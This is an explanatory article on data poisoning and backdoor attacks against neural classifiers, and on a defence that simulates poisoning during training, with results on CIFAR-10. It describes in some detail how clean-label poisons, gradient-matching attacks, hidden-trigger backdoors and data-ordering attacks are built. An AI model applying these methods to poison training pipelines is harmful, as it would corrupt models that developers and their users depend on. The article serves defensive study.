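# Adversarial training against data poisoning and backdoors with a simulated attacker

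## Data poisoning and the attacker who can change only data

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data to make the model misbehave. Image classifiers and language models learn from collections too large for anyone to look through, and programs copy much of the material from web pages automatically. Anyone who can put a picture online might therefore get it into a training set. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. They also list cases outside the laboratory. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and in 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Today's large general-purpose models face the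 same threat. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, add that poisoning can make it much easier to find out whether a given record was in a model's training set.

Some defenders try to filter out suspicious examples before training, and some try to repair the model afterwards. Others change the training itself. One family of defences simulates the poisoning attack during training so that the model learns to resist the real one. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called poison immunity, which simulates the attack in every training batch. How much protection the simulation gives depends on what the simulated attacker knows and is allowed to do.

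### How training responds to data

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, usually written θ. An image classifier takes in an image and returns a probability for each class. To train it, a developer chooses a loss function, which measures how far the network's predictions lie from the correct labels, and looks for parameters that make the total loss over the training set as small as possible. Nobody can solve that problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approach a solution in many small steps. The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent. The software draws a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient of their loss, which is the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

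θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ; batch k)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a small image dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes such as frog, dog and airplane. Training on it for 40 epochs in batches of 128 takes about 15,600 steps.

Each example in a batch adds its own gradient to the update, so whoever controls an example controls a small part of it. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses this. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of an otter as a dog. Adding that photograph to the training set with the label "dog" would train the network to make this mistake. An attacker who cannot do so can slightly alter some ordinary dog pictures so that their combined gradient points in nearly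 the same direction as the mislabelled otter's would. When the victim trains on the altered pictures with a normal procedure, each step that fits them also moves the network towards classifying the otter as a dog.

Mathematically, the attacker faces one optimisation problem nested inside another:

choose Δ to minimise L(otter, "dog"; θ(Δ)), where θ(Δ) minimises the training loss on the data altered by Δ

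Solving this directly would require tracing each pixel's effect through the entire training run, which is infeasible for deep networks. Matching gradients is a shortcut that requires only one trained network and about as much computing as a single epoch of training.

### What attackers want

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen, unmodified test input. For example, a smuggler might want a baggage scanner to classify the image of one particular suitcase as safe. A backdoor attack teaches the model to give the attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger is present. In the standard example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a street-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the sign carried a certain sticker. Availability poisoning reduces accuracy on all clean test data, so a classifier trained on poisoned photographs might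 confuse cats, trucks and ships.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker must choose a specific input, such as a particular suitcase, before training starts, but doesn't need to change anything afterwards. An attacker with a backdoor can use it on any stop sign, for example, but someone must first put the trigger, such as a sticker, on the sign.

The main difference for the defender is that availability poisoning shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, often before anyone deploys the model, while a targeted attack may barely change them. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) added one poisoned image to the training data of a classifier that told dogs from fish, and repeated the experiment 1,099 times with a different target each time. The attack succeeded every time, while accuracy on the other test images fell by an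 average of 0.2% from 99.5%. This setting was easy for the attacker because the researchers retrained only the last layer of an existing network, and that layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, on CIFAR-10, they needed about 50 poisoned images per target and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

Researchers therefore report two numbers, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines for backdoors. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test data. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger to which the model gives the attacker's chosen label. For targeted poisoning, where each trial has a single target, the attack success rate is the share of successful trials.

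Attacks also differ in what they do to labels. Gu and colleagues stamped a small pattern on training images and changed the labels to the class they wanted, which is simple and effective, but a person who looked at a stop sign marked "speed limit" would notice. Clean-label poisons keep their correct labels, and the attacker alters only the image. Shafahi and colleagues made theirs by starting from a base image b, say a dog, and searching for a poison p that the network represents internally much as it represents the target t, a fish:

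p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The function f gives the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. The left-hand term pulls the poison towards the fish in that internal representation, and the right-hand term keeps it looking like the original dog, so a human checker labels it "dog". If the developer retrains only the last layer, the boundary between the classes has to shift to put the poison on the dog side, and this shift puts the nearby fish there too. The attacker needs no access to the labelling process and can simply leave the picture on the web for the developer to collect.

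### Two limits on the tampering

An attacker with unlimited freedom over the training data could teach a model anything, so researchers state two limits. One is the ε budget, the largest change the attacker may make to one input. Researchers usually measure this change with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Colour images store each pixel as three values from 0 to 255, and a budget of 16/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to 16 in either direction, about 6% of its range. Papers often write this as ε = 16. A small budget also keeps a poison clean-label, because an image of a dog still clearly shows a dog after a change this small.

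A patch trigger completely overwrites a few pixels and leaves the rest alone, so the natural limit on the attacker is the number of pixels changed, the ℓ0 measure. The notation can mislead, because Geiping and colleagues (2021) write ε = 16 both for faint changes spread over a whole image and for a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, the first limit lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly, while the second lets the attacker replace 16 pixels with anything. A defense's resistance to one kind of change is therefore little evidence of its resistance to the other.

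The poison fraction is the share of training examples that the attacker may alter. On CIFAR-10, 1% means 500 of the 50,000 training images. Attackers can often succeed with less. *Witches' Brew* compromised a network trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, by altering 0.1% of the images within a budget of 8/255. The poison fraction sometimes has a natural upper limit too. To change the label the network gives one target image, *Witches' Brew* alters training images from a single class. Each of CIFAR-10's ten classes has 5,000 training images, so the attack can alter at most 10% of the training set.

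Researchers choose both limits rather than deriving them from what real attackers can do. A defence that works when an attacker can alter 1% of the data by at most 16/255 per pixel has not been shown to work against one who can alter 5% of the data or repaint part of an image.

### Ordinary adversarial training

The idea of training against an imitated attack comes from work on a different threat. At test time, an attacker can often fool a finished classifier by adding a faint, carefully computed perturbation to the image it is about to classify. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the defence as a min-max problem:

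minimise over θ the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem in the formula is the attacker's task, which is to find the perturbation δ within the ε budget that most raises the loss on an image x with correct label y. The outer problem is to find parameters that keep the loss low even on those worst-case images. Ordinary adversarial training alternates between the two. It perturbs each batch to raise the loss as much as possible, then takes a normal training step on the perturbed images with their correct labels.

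For the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. The gradient is the same kind of object as in training, but this time the software computes it for the pixels while the parameters stay fixed, and moves uphill:

xⱼ₊₁ = Π[ xⱼ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xⱼ, y)) ]

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, starting from a random point within the budget. For example, a pixel with an original value of 100 might start at 103. If the loss keeps rising with brightness, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108, where it stays.

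To check whether this approximate search comes close to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The perturbations it found were all different but raised the loss by nearly the same amount, which suggests that other gradient-based methods would not do much better. The quality of the inner attack matters a great deal. When they trained with a crude one-step attack at a large budget, the networks adapted to the narrow set of perturbations it produced and had no resistance to the multi-step version. Adversarial training also lowered the clean accuracy of their 2017 CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%, and a 20-step attack by someone with full access to the adversarially trained network still reduced its accuracy to 45.8%.

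Ordinary adversarial training simulates an attacker who alters the image being classified to raise the model's loss on it. A targeted poisoner instead alters training images to lower the loss on a different image paired with a wrong label, and the damage appears only after the model has trained on the altered images. Ordinary adversarial training gives some protection against poisons because both attackers make small changes to pixels. Simulating poisoning itself requires a different inner step and explicitly stating what the simulated attacker knows.

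### What the simulated attacker knows

The surrogate attacker is the imitation attacker that a defender runs during training. In their 2021 paper, Geiping and colleagues assume that it knows the network's architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate and the defence itself. If the developer starts from an existing model, the surrogate attacker also knows that model's exact parameters. However, it cannot influence the training run or predict the random initial values of the parameters and the random order in which examples fall into batches.

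Unlike the attacker, the defender does not know which test image is the target or what the trigger looks like, so it has to train against stand-ins for them. The defender also has no vetted set of clean data. Some competing methods assume one, for example to retrain a suspect model, but Geiping and colleagues object that after a breach of the data supply, it may be impossible to tell which data is still clean. The defender does choose the ε budget within which to seek protection.

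Geiping and colleagues call this a "near worst-case analysis", which is a fair description for an attacker who can change only data. Such an attacker has to finish the poisons before training begins, so their effect depends on how well the attacker has predicted the training run's response to them. Under this threat model, the attacker knows everything that is predictable in principle. The only things the attacker doesn't know are the random draws that the defender's computer has yet to make. A real attacker will usually know less, and each missing detail makes the poisons less effective.

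Randomness in training provides little protection on its own. Shuffling prevents the attacker from knowing which batch a poison will land in, but each epoch still includes every poison once, and its average contribution to the gradient over many shuffles is unchanged. *MetaPoison* (2020) was the first clean-label method to succeed against deep networks that the victim trained from scratch with random initial parameters. The attack in *Witches' Brew* also succeeded, though the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not the initialisation or the batches.

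The analysis is only near the worst case, for two reasons. It assumes the worst about what the attacker knows, but the ε budget and the poison fraction still limit what the attacker can do. Also, a surrogate attacker is only as strong as the algorithm that simulates it. A model can learn to resist a weak algorithm and remain vulnerable to a better one, as happened with the one-step attack in ordinary adversarial training. A convincing test therefore needs an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence.

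### Attacks that need control of training

Some attackers control more than the data, and training on simulated poisons was not designed to stop them. In the original scenario of Gu and colleagues, a customer sends a dataset to an outside company and receives a trained network. A dishonest company can poison the data, but it can also change the learning rate or batch size, or set the parameters directly. The customer can check only the network's accuracy on held-out images, and a backdoor leaves that accuracy intact.

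An attacker who controls only the order of the training data can do serious harm. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) wrote out the combined effect of all the steps in one epoch. The main term is the sum of the batch gradients, which is the same in any order. The next term, proportional to the square of the learning rate (η²), depends on the order of the batches. When the data is shuffled randomly, this term is harmless noise, but malicious software between the disk and the training program can make it large by supplying the examples in a damaging order.

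Shumailov and colleagues cut the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 26% and 31% by rearranging which images shared a batch. They also planted backdoors by picking clean images whose gradients resembled those of poisoned ones. The trigger then worked 91% of the time for an attacker with access to the model and 68% without it, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned data. All the images were genuine and correctly labelled, so the attack works even with an ε budget of zero, and a surrogate attacker that only perturbs images cannot simulate it.

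Other attackers change the parameters directly. Abbasi and colleagues describe tampered versions of published models that pass a backdoor on to whoever builds on them, and hardware attacks that flip individual bits in memory, in one case a single bit. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending in parameter updates, and one malicious participant can submit a corrupted update. Attackers can also tamper with the training code. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that manipulates the random numbers a network uses during training to lower its performance on chosen classes. The useful measures against this kind of tampering are checks on where a model and its code came from and whether anyone has altered them since.

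### The surrogate attacker and the surrogate model

A real attacker who can change only data never sees the victim's model, which does not exist yet when the poisons are released. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model to stand in for the victim's and uses it to prepare the poisons, which may not transfer to the victim's model. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried to make clean-label poisons that work on a network unknown to the attacker. Until then, others had demonstrated such attacks only with complete knowledge of the victim. In *Witches' Brew*, the attacker also crops, shifts and flips the images at random while preparing them, because the victim's training software will probably do the same.

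The simulated attacker runs inside the defender's training program, so it can compute its poisons on the network being trained, using the current parameters, and doesn't need a surrogate model. This gives the defender an advantage, since a few attack steps on the actual model can be as effective as many on an imperfect copy. A real attacker who knows about the defence can reduce this advantage by training a surrogate model with the same defence and settings. Geiping and colleagues found no better way to attack their own method.

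## Running a poisoning attack inside every training batch

Poison immunity adds a short simulated attack to ordinary training. Before each update, the training program splits the batch into simulated poisons and targets, and alters the poisons to make the network misclassify the targets. It then trains the network on the whole batch with the correct labels. Geiping and colleagues derive this procedure by writing targeted poisoning as an optimisation problem and then adding the defender to it.

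### The attacker's problem

The nested problem from the otter example has the same form for any target xₜ and wrong label y′. The attacker chooses the poisons xₚ, each within the ε budget of an original training image:

choose xₚ to minimise L(xₜ, y′; θ\*), where θ\* minimises the training loss on the poisons xₚ, with their correct labels yₚ, and on the clean data

Nested problems like this, called bilevel problems, are hard even for very simple models. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, studied a classifier that converts a weighted sum of the input features into a probability. Their attacker inserts a few new training points to raise the model's loss on the clean ones. For this model, the victim's problem has exactly one solution, the point where the gradient of the (regularised) training loss is zero, so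 the researchers could replace the inner problem with an exactly equivalent equation. This made it feasible to find good attacks, which worsened the model's predictions on most of eight datasets. Proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult.

Training a deep network has no single solution, and the result depends on the random initial parameters and the order of the batches. *MetaPoison* approximates a run of roughly 100,000 steps by looking only two steps ahead. Poisons prepared on one network fitted that network's parameters at that epoch and failed on newly initialised networks, so *MetaPoison* averages the attack over 24 networks at different stages of training. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues put the total computation for this at the equivalent of 8,893 epochs of training. They proposed gradient matching, which needs less computation and is the attack that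 poison immunity simulates.

### Gradient matching

The idea behind gradient matching is to replace the whole training run with a single step. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, set out the argument for an attack on models that handle both images and text, and it applies equally to classifiers. Let gₜ be the gradient of the attacker's loss, that is, the loss on the target with the wrong label. Let gₚ be the gradient of the training loss on the poisons, and g₀ the gradient on the clean data. One training step of length η moves the parameters by −η(g₀ + gₚ). If the step is short, the attacker's loss changes by approximately

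−η (gₜ · g₀ + gₜ · gₚ)

The attacker controls only the second product, and for gradients of a given length it is largest when the two point the same way.

The attack measures the agreement between the two gradients by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. It searches for poisons that minimise

B = 1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖)

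Dividing by the lengths of the gradients leaves only their directions to match. Gradients vary greatly in length between the start and end of training, so no fixed set of poisons could match their lengths throughout. For small, narrow networks, however, Geiping and colleagues found that matching length as well as direction sometimes makes the attack stronger.

Improving a poison requires computing how each pixel affects the poison's gradient, so the program differentiates twice, first with respect to the network's parameters and then with respect to the pixels. It adjusts the pixels with signed Adam, an update rule that smooths the direction over recent steps and keeps only its sign, and projects the result back into the ε budget after each step. In *Witches' Brew*, the attack takes 250 such steps on a network already trained on clean data, whose parameters stay fixed. It repeats this process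 from eight random perturbations and keeps the poisons with the lowest B. All the poisons come from the class y′, so training on them already pushes the network towards the label the attacker wants.

Researchers still use gradient matching as a standard test, but its success rate varies widely between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make models misclassify each of 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10 as each of the nine other classes, altering 1% of the training data. The average success rate across the 900 attacks was 79%. About 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

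### The defender's part in the problem

Geiping and colleagues turn the attacker's problem into a game by letting the defender alter the training data as well. In the first section's formula for the otter, Δ was the attacker's change to the data. Here it is a change that the defender adds to the poisons. In simplified form, the game is:

the attacker chooses xₚ to lower L(xₜ, y′; θ\*)

the defender chooses Δ to lower L(xₜ, yₜ; θ\*)

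where θ\* minimises the training loss on xₚ + Δ and the clean data

Both players act on the same trained parameters, but the attacker wants the model to label the target y′, and the defender wants it to give the true label yₜ. With no limit on Δ, the defender could erase the poison by choosing Δ = −xₚ. But the defender would have to know which training images are poisons, and could then delete them instead.

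Since the defender doesn't know the target either, Geiping and colleagues replace it with images drawn at random from the training data, and treat other random training images as the poisons:

minimise the average, over random draws of xₚ and xₜ, of L(xₜ, yₜ; θ\*), with the attacker choosing the best poisons for each draw

The defender can estimate this average from ordinary training data, without knowing anything about the real attack. But minimizing the average is a weaker goal than stopping a real attacker, who can pick an easy target, because the average gives every image equal weight. Xu and colleagues measured how consistently a network classified each test image correctly during clean training. For the images it classified least consistently, attacks succeeded 94% of the time on average. For the most consistent ones, the figure fell as low as 47% for some wrong labels. They recommend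 that defenders find the most vulnerable images in advance and protect those first, but poison immunity does not favor vulnerable images when it draws its simulated targets.

### What happens in each batch

The training procedure is short. With the batch size of 128 that Geiping and colleagues used, and a mixing probability s of 0.75, each update goes as follows:

1. The program draws 128 images and makes each one a simulated poison with probability 0.75 and a simulated target otherwise. On average this gives 96 poisons and 32 targets.
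2. It finds the commonest label among the poisons and temporarily assigns this label to the targets.
3. It runs five steps of gradient matching. These alter the poisons, within the ε budget, so that their combined gradient points towards giving the targets the wrong label.
4. It restores the targets' true labels and puts the two groups back together. The poisons have kept their own labels throughout.
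5. It updates the network on the whole batch in the usual way and discards the altered images.

An image can be a poison in one epoch and a target in the next. If it is a poison again later, the program computes a new perturbation for it, because the network has changed.

Five steps would be very few for a real attack. Geiping and colleagues used 240 when they attacked their own defence. Fewer steps can suffice in the simulation because it runs on the actual network and its poisons have to work only once. Real poisons must also survive the victim's random crops and flips. In *Witches' Brew*, poisons prepared without crops and flips succeeded every time against a victim who used neither, but only 32.5% of the time against one who used both. Success against the second victim rose to 91% when the attacker also used crops and flips to prepare the poisons.

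The choice of the wrong label also imitates the real attack. A real attacker takes all the poisons from the class y′, but a random batch contains a mixture of classes, and 96 CIFAR-10 images include only about ten from each class on average. If the program picked the wrong label at random, only a handful of poisons might have that label and push the network towards it. Choosing the most common label gives the attack as many such poisons as the batch allows.

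The defender can simulate attacks other than gradient matching. In Fowl and Geiping's software library, *data poisoning*, the defence is an optional training setting. Changing part of the setting's name replaces gradient matching with feature collision, the attack from *Poison Frogs!*. The defender also chooses s. A higher value puts more poisons in each batch and leaves fewer unaltered images to learn from, which affects clean accuracy.

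Any real poisons in the training data go through the same procedure, since the program can't distinguish them from other images. With s = 0.75, it treats a real poison as a simulated one in three out of four epochs on average, and changes its pixels again before training on it. These changes could weaken the attacker's carefully computed pattern even if the network had learned nothing about resisting poisons. The defence may therefore work both by training the network to resist poisons and by disturbing the poisons themselves.

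### An example with two weights

A model with two weights is small enough to follow by hand. It takes an input x = (x₁, x₂) and gives class 1 the probability

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the sum in brackets is positive, the model chooses class 1, and if it is negative, class 0. This is the logistic model that Costa and colleagues studied, without the regularisation term, which penalises large weights. The gradient of its loss on one example is

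(predicted probability − label) × x

The step size is 1 and both weights start at 0, so the model initially gives every input a probability of 0.5. The target, (1, 0), belongs to class 0. The attacker wants the model to put it in class 1 and may alter one training point, (0, 1), which belongs to class 1.

The mislabelled target would have the gradient (0.5 − 1) × (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0). The training point has the gradient (0.5 − 1) × (0, 1) = (0, −0.5). The two gradients are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. One step on the unaltered point gives the weights (0, 0.5) and leaves the target's probability at 0.5.

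Suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5. The attacker does best by moving the point to (0.5, 0.5), where its gradient is (−0.25, −0.25) and the cosine rises to 0.71. A step on this poison subtracts the gradient and gives w = (0.25, 0.25). The target's sum is then 0.25 and its probability of belonging to class 1 is 56%, so the model misclassifies it, even though the attacker didn't change the target and the poison still has its correct label.

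Poison immunity would put the target in the same batch with its true label. The target's gradient is then (0.5 − 0) × (1, 0) = (0.5, 0). Adding the poison's gradient gives (0.25, −0.25), and the step gives w = (−0.25, 0.25). The target's sum is −0.25 and its probability of class 1 is 44%, so the model classifies it correctly. The original training point (0, 1) has a sum of 0.25 and is also classified correctly. The poison at (0.5, 0.5) lies on the boundary.

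| Training step | New weights | Target's probability of class 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered point only | (0, 0.5) | 50% | Undecided |
| Poison only | (0.25, 0.25) | 56% | Wrong |
| Poison and correctly labelled target | (−0.25, 0.25) | 44% | Correct |

The example makes the attack easy because the model starts out tied between the labels, so even a tiny update can change its answer. Xu and colleagues measure this vulnerability by the "poisoning distance". They take a trained model, compute the gradient for the target with the wrong label, and find the shortest single step that changes the model's answer. At the starting weights (0, 0), a step of any length is enough. After the defended update, at (−0.25, 0.25), the step must be about 0.44 long. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, targets with a larger poisoning distance were generally harder to poison.

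### From the game to the algorithm

The algorithm doesn't follow directly from the game. In the game, the defender protects the target by choosing Δ, a change to the training data. The algorithm has no Δ. Only the simulated attacker changes the data, and the defender responds by updating the network's weights. A solution for the weights isn't automatically a solution for Δ.

An earlier formulation fits the algorithm better. In a workshop version of the work, Geiping and colleagues gave the defender the weights from the start and used Δ for the attacker's change:

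minimise over θ the average of L(xₚ + Δ, yₚ; θ) + L(xₜ, yₜ; θ), where Δ is the attacker's best perturbation for the current θ

The training loop follows this formula closely. It finds Δ for the current weights, then lowers the loss on the poisons and the targets together. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the attacker tries to raise the same loss that training lowers. Unlike the original poisoning problem, the formula doesn't require training a network on the poisons to find θ\*, because the attacker's success depends only on the current network.

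Even with this formula, the update is a shortcut, because it ignores how a change in the weights affects the defender's loss by changing which poisons are best for the attacker. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker raises the same loss that the defender lowers, so Mądry and colleagues could appeal to Danskin's theorem. Under this theorem, a defender who has found the worst perturbation can hold it fixed and follow the gradient of the loss at that point. The theorem doesn't cover poison immunity, where the simulated attacker minimises B, the mismatch between gradients, while the defender minimises the classification loss. There is therefore no general guarantee that the updates lead towards a solution.

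FLORAL, a later defence against a simpler attacker, has a firmer theoretical basis. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) describe it in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*. It trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible, against a simulated attacker who flips labels but leaves the inputs alone. Bal and colleagues considered having the attacker maximise the model's loss, as in ordinary adversarial training, but rejected this because the loss is only a stand-in for the number of errors, and because such an attacker would concentrate on points far from the boundary between the classes, where a flipped label is easy to spot.

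Bal and colleagues gave the two sides separate objectives in a Stackelberg game, where one player moves first and the other responds. In each round, the simulated attacker ranks the training points by their influence on the decision boundary and flips the labels of a few chosen at random from the top of the list. The model then takes one training step on the altered data. They proved that if the step size is small enough and the model starts close enough to an equilibrium of the game, it stays close and converges to it. The proof depends on the attacker choosing the same labels whenever the model is near the equilibrium. That condition doesn't carry over to gradient matching on a deep network, where the poisons' pixels shift continuously as the weights change. The proof also covers only whether training converges, so Bal and colleagues used experiments to examine how well the resulting model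 withstands a real attack.

For poison immunity, the equations are best read as motivation for training on simulated poisons and targets together. Evidence that this training protects a network has to come from attacking the network.

### One step against a whole training run

A simulated poison affects a single update, but a real poison stays in the dataset, so the network trains on it once per epoch, or 40 times in a 40-epoch run.

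In the example with two weights, the defended update leaves the weights at (−0.25, 0.25), and the model classifies the target correctly. Suppose the next two updates use only the poison at (0.5, 0.5). The first moves the weights to (0, 0.5), which puts the target on the decision boundary. The second moves them to about (0.22, 0.72), and the target is in the wrong class again. If each update also includes the correctly labelled target, the model keeps classifying it correctly. But in a real attack the target isn't in the training set, so the network has to learn resistance from other images that served as simulated targets, and that resistance has to carry over to an image it has never trained on.

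The order of moves also differs. A real attacker has to predict how the poisons will affect training, while the simulated attacker only has to respond to the network in its current state.

The simulated attack is also much denser and briefer than a real one. If a real attacker alters 1% of the training data, a batch of 128 contains between one and two poisons on average, and all the poisons in the dataset serve a single target. In the simulation, about 96 poisons are aimed at about 32 targets at once.

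There are still good reasons to expect training against single steps to help. Gradient matching is itself built on a single-step approximation, and in *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues proved when such an attack works over a whole run. If the victim's steps are short enough and the training gradient points at least partly in the attacker's direction from some stage onwards, each step from then on lowers the attacker's loss, and the parameters approach a point where that loss can't easily fall further. The attack optimises this alignment for only one set of parameters, so the condition isn't guaranteed to hold. But when they measured the alignment in an 18-layer network, it stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data. On clean data it became negative after the first phase, so normal training was pulling the network away from the attacker's goal.

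This suggests how poison immunity might work over a whole run. At every stage of training, it simulates the attack on the network's current parameters and trains the network to give the targets their true labels. If this prevents fixed poisons from keeping their gradient aligned with the attacker's, it removes the condition on which the proof depends. *MetaPoison* succeeds with a look-ahead of two steps, which also suggests that much of a poison's effect is visible early. The paper cites a theoretical result that, under mild conditions, the error from looking only a few steps ahead shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

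The alignment condition is sufficient for an attack to succeed, but not necessary. An attacker could look for poisons that do little in any one step but cause harm through their combined effect over many steps. The approximation behind gradient matching leaves out such effects, and a simulated attacker that runs gradient matching one update at a time doesn't expose the network to them during training.

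## Tests against targeted poisoning on CIFAR-10

Most of the evidence for poison immunity comes from experiments Geiping and colleagues ran in 2021. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with several published attacks, trained networks on the poisoned data with and without the defence, and measured how often the attacks succeeded. Success rates ranged from 56% to 100% without the defence and from 0% to 40% with it.

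### The set-up

The victim in these tests was ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. The attacker could typically alter 1% of the training images, changing each pixel value by up to 16/255. Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials in most settings, each with a randomly chosen target to attack and a separately trained network. The random choice matters because poisoning works better between related classes, so testing only cats against dogs would make the attacks look stronger than they are on average. The mixing probability s was 0.75 against targeted attacks and 0.5 against backdoors.

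The tests covered three ways of training a network: training it from scratch, fine-tuning all the layers of an existing network, and retraining only the last layer of an existing network. In the second and third scenarios, the attacker had an exact copy of the starting network, even if that network had been trained with the defence. The starting network had also been trained on CIFAR-10, the same dataset the developer then used for retraining. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) used the same setup and pointed out that it isn't true transfer learning, where the second dataset would be new. The setup is closer to a worst case for the defender.

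### The attacks

Feature collision, the attack from *Poison Frogs!*, makes a dog picture resemble the target fish in the network's internal representation. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the boundary between the classes rotated by 23 degrees on average. When all the layers are trained, training can adjust the early layers so that the poison moves back among the dogs, and the boundary then hardly moves. They therefore needed many more poisons in that scenario, each with a faint copy of the target blended in.

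Feature collision also tends to fail if the victim's network represents images differently from the attacker's surrogate model. Convex Polytope, an attack by Zhu and colleagues, tries to avoid this by surrounding the target with several poisons. The last layer of a classifier is linear, so if it labels all the poisons "dog", it must also label every point between them "dog". But the search can stop as soon as the poisons enclose the target, so the target often ends up just inside the edge, where a small difference between the two networks can put it outside.

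Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed this by placing the target in the middle. For k poisons p₁ to pₖ and a target t, their attack minimises

‖f(t) − (1/k) Σ f(pⱼ)‖² / ‖f(t)‖²

averaged over several surrogate models, where f gives a network's internal representation of an image. Convex Polytope searches for the best weighting of the poisons as well as for the poisons themselves. Bullseye Polytope gives them equal weights and so skips the slowest part of the computation. Making ten poisons took seven minutes, compared with 603 for Convex Polytope.

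*MetaPoison*, the attack that simulates two training steps ahead, changes each pixel value by up to 8 and slightly shifts the colours across the whole image.

The last attack, from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019), is a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify any cat with a certain small patch as a dog. The attacker puts the patch on some cat pictures, then alters dog pictures within the ε budget until the network represents them much like the patched cats. The attacker adds only the altered dog pictures to the training set, with their correct labels. The network then learns to label the internal representation of a patched cat as "dog". In tests on ImageNet photographs, a patch covering less than 2% of the image, placed at random positions on new images, reduced a two-class network's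 accuracy from 98% to 40%.

### Success rates with and without the defence

The table shows the main results. The surrogate attacker in the defender's training generally ran the same kind of attack as the real one.

| Attack | Training scenario | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
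| Bullseye Polytope | All layers fine-tuned | 75% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer retrained | 100% | 10% |
| Feature collision | Last layer retrained | 100% | 15% |
| Gradient matching (variant) | Last layer retrained | 95% | 0% |
| Convex Polytope | Last layer retrained | 90% | 40% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer retrained | 55.6% | 24.8% |

Twenty trials are enough to establish that the defence works against these attacks, since gradient matching went from 18 successes to none, which chance can't plausibly explain. But twenty trials are too few to measure the remaining risk. An attack that succeeds 14% of the time would still fail in all 20 trials in about one experiment out of 20. A 10% success rate here means two successes in 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%. So we can't tell from the table whether the defence is better against gradient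 matching than against feature collision.

Among the targeted attacks, the defense did worst against Convex Polytope, which is puzzling because Bullseye Polytope is the stronger attack on undefended networks. The Convex Polytope result is also the least certain. The margins of error that Geiping and colleagues report for it match ten trials, and four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between 12% and 74%. They may have run so few trials because the attack is slow. Xu and colleagues left it out of their own experiments because a single attack took more than an hour, compared with 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope.

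For the MetaPoison test, unlike the others, Geiping and colleagues used poisons that already existed. These had a budget of 8/255 and targeted ten pictures of birds. Their makers couldn't have taken the defence into account, so the 10% is the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know about it.

Liu and colleagues later repeated the gradient matching test, again with 20 poisoned datasets, but trained for 80 epochs instead of 40. The attack succeeded 75% of the time on an undefended network. Against poison immunity, it succeeded 15% of the time with s = 0.25, 10% with s = 0.5 and 0% with s = 0.75. These small differences could be chance, but they are consistent with more simulated poisons giving more protection. In the same test, the attack succeeded 60% of the time against ordinary adversarial training.

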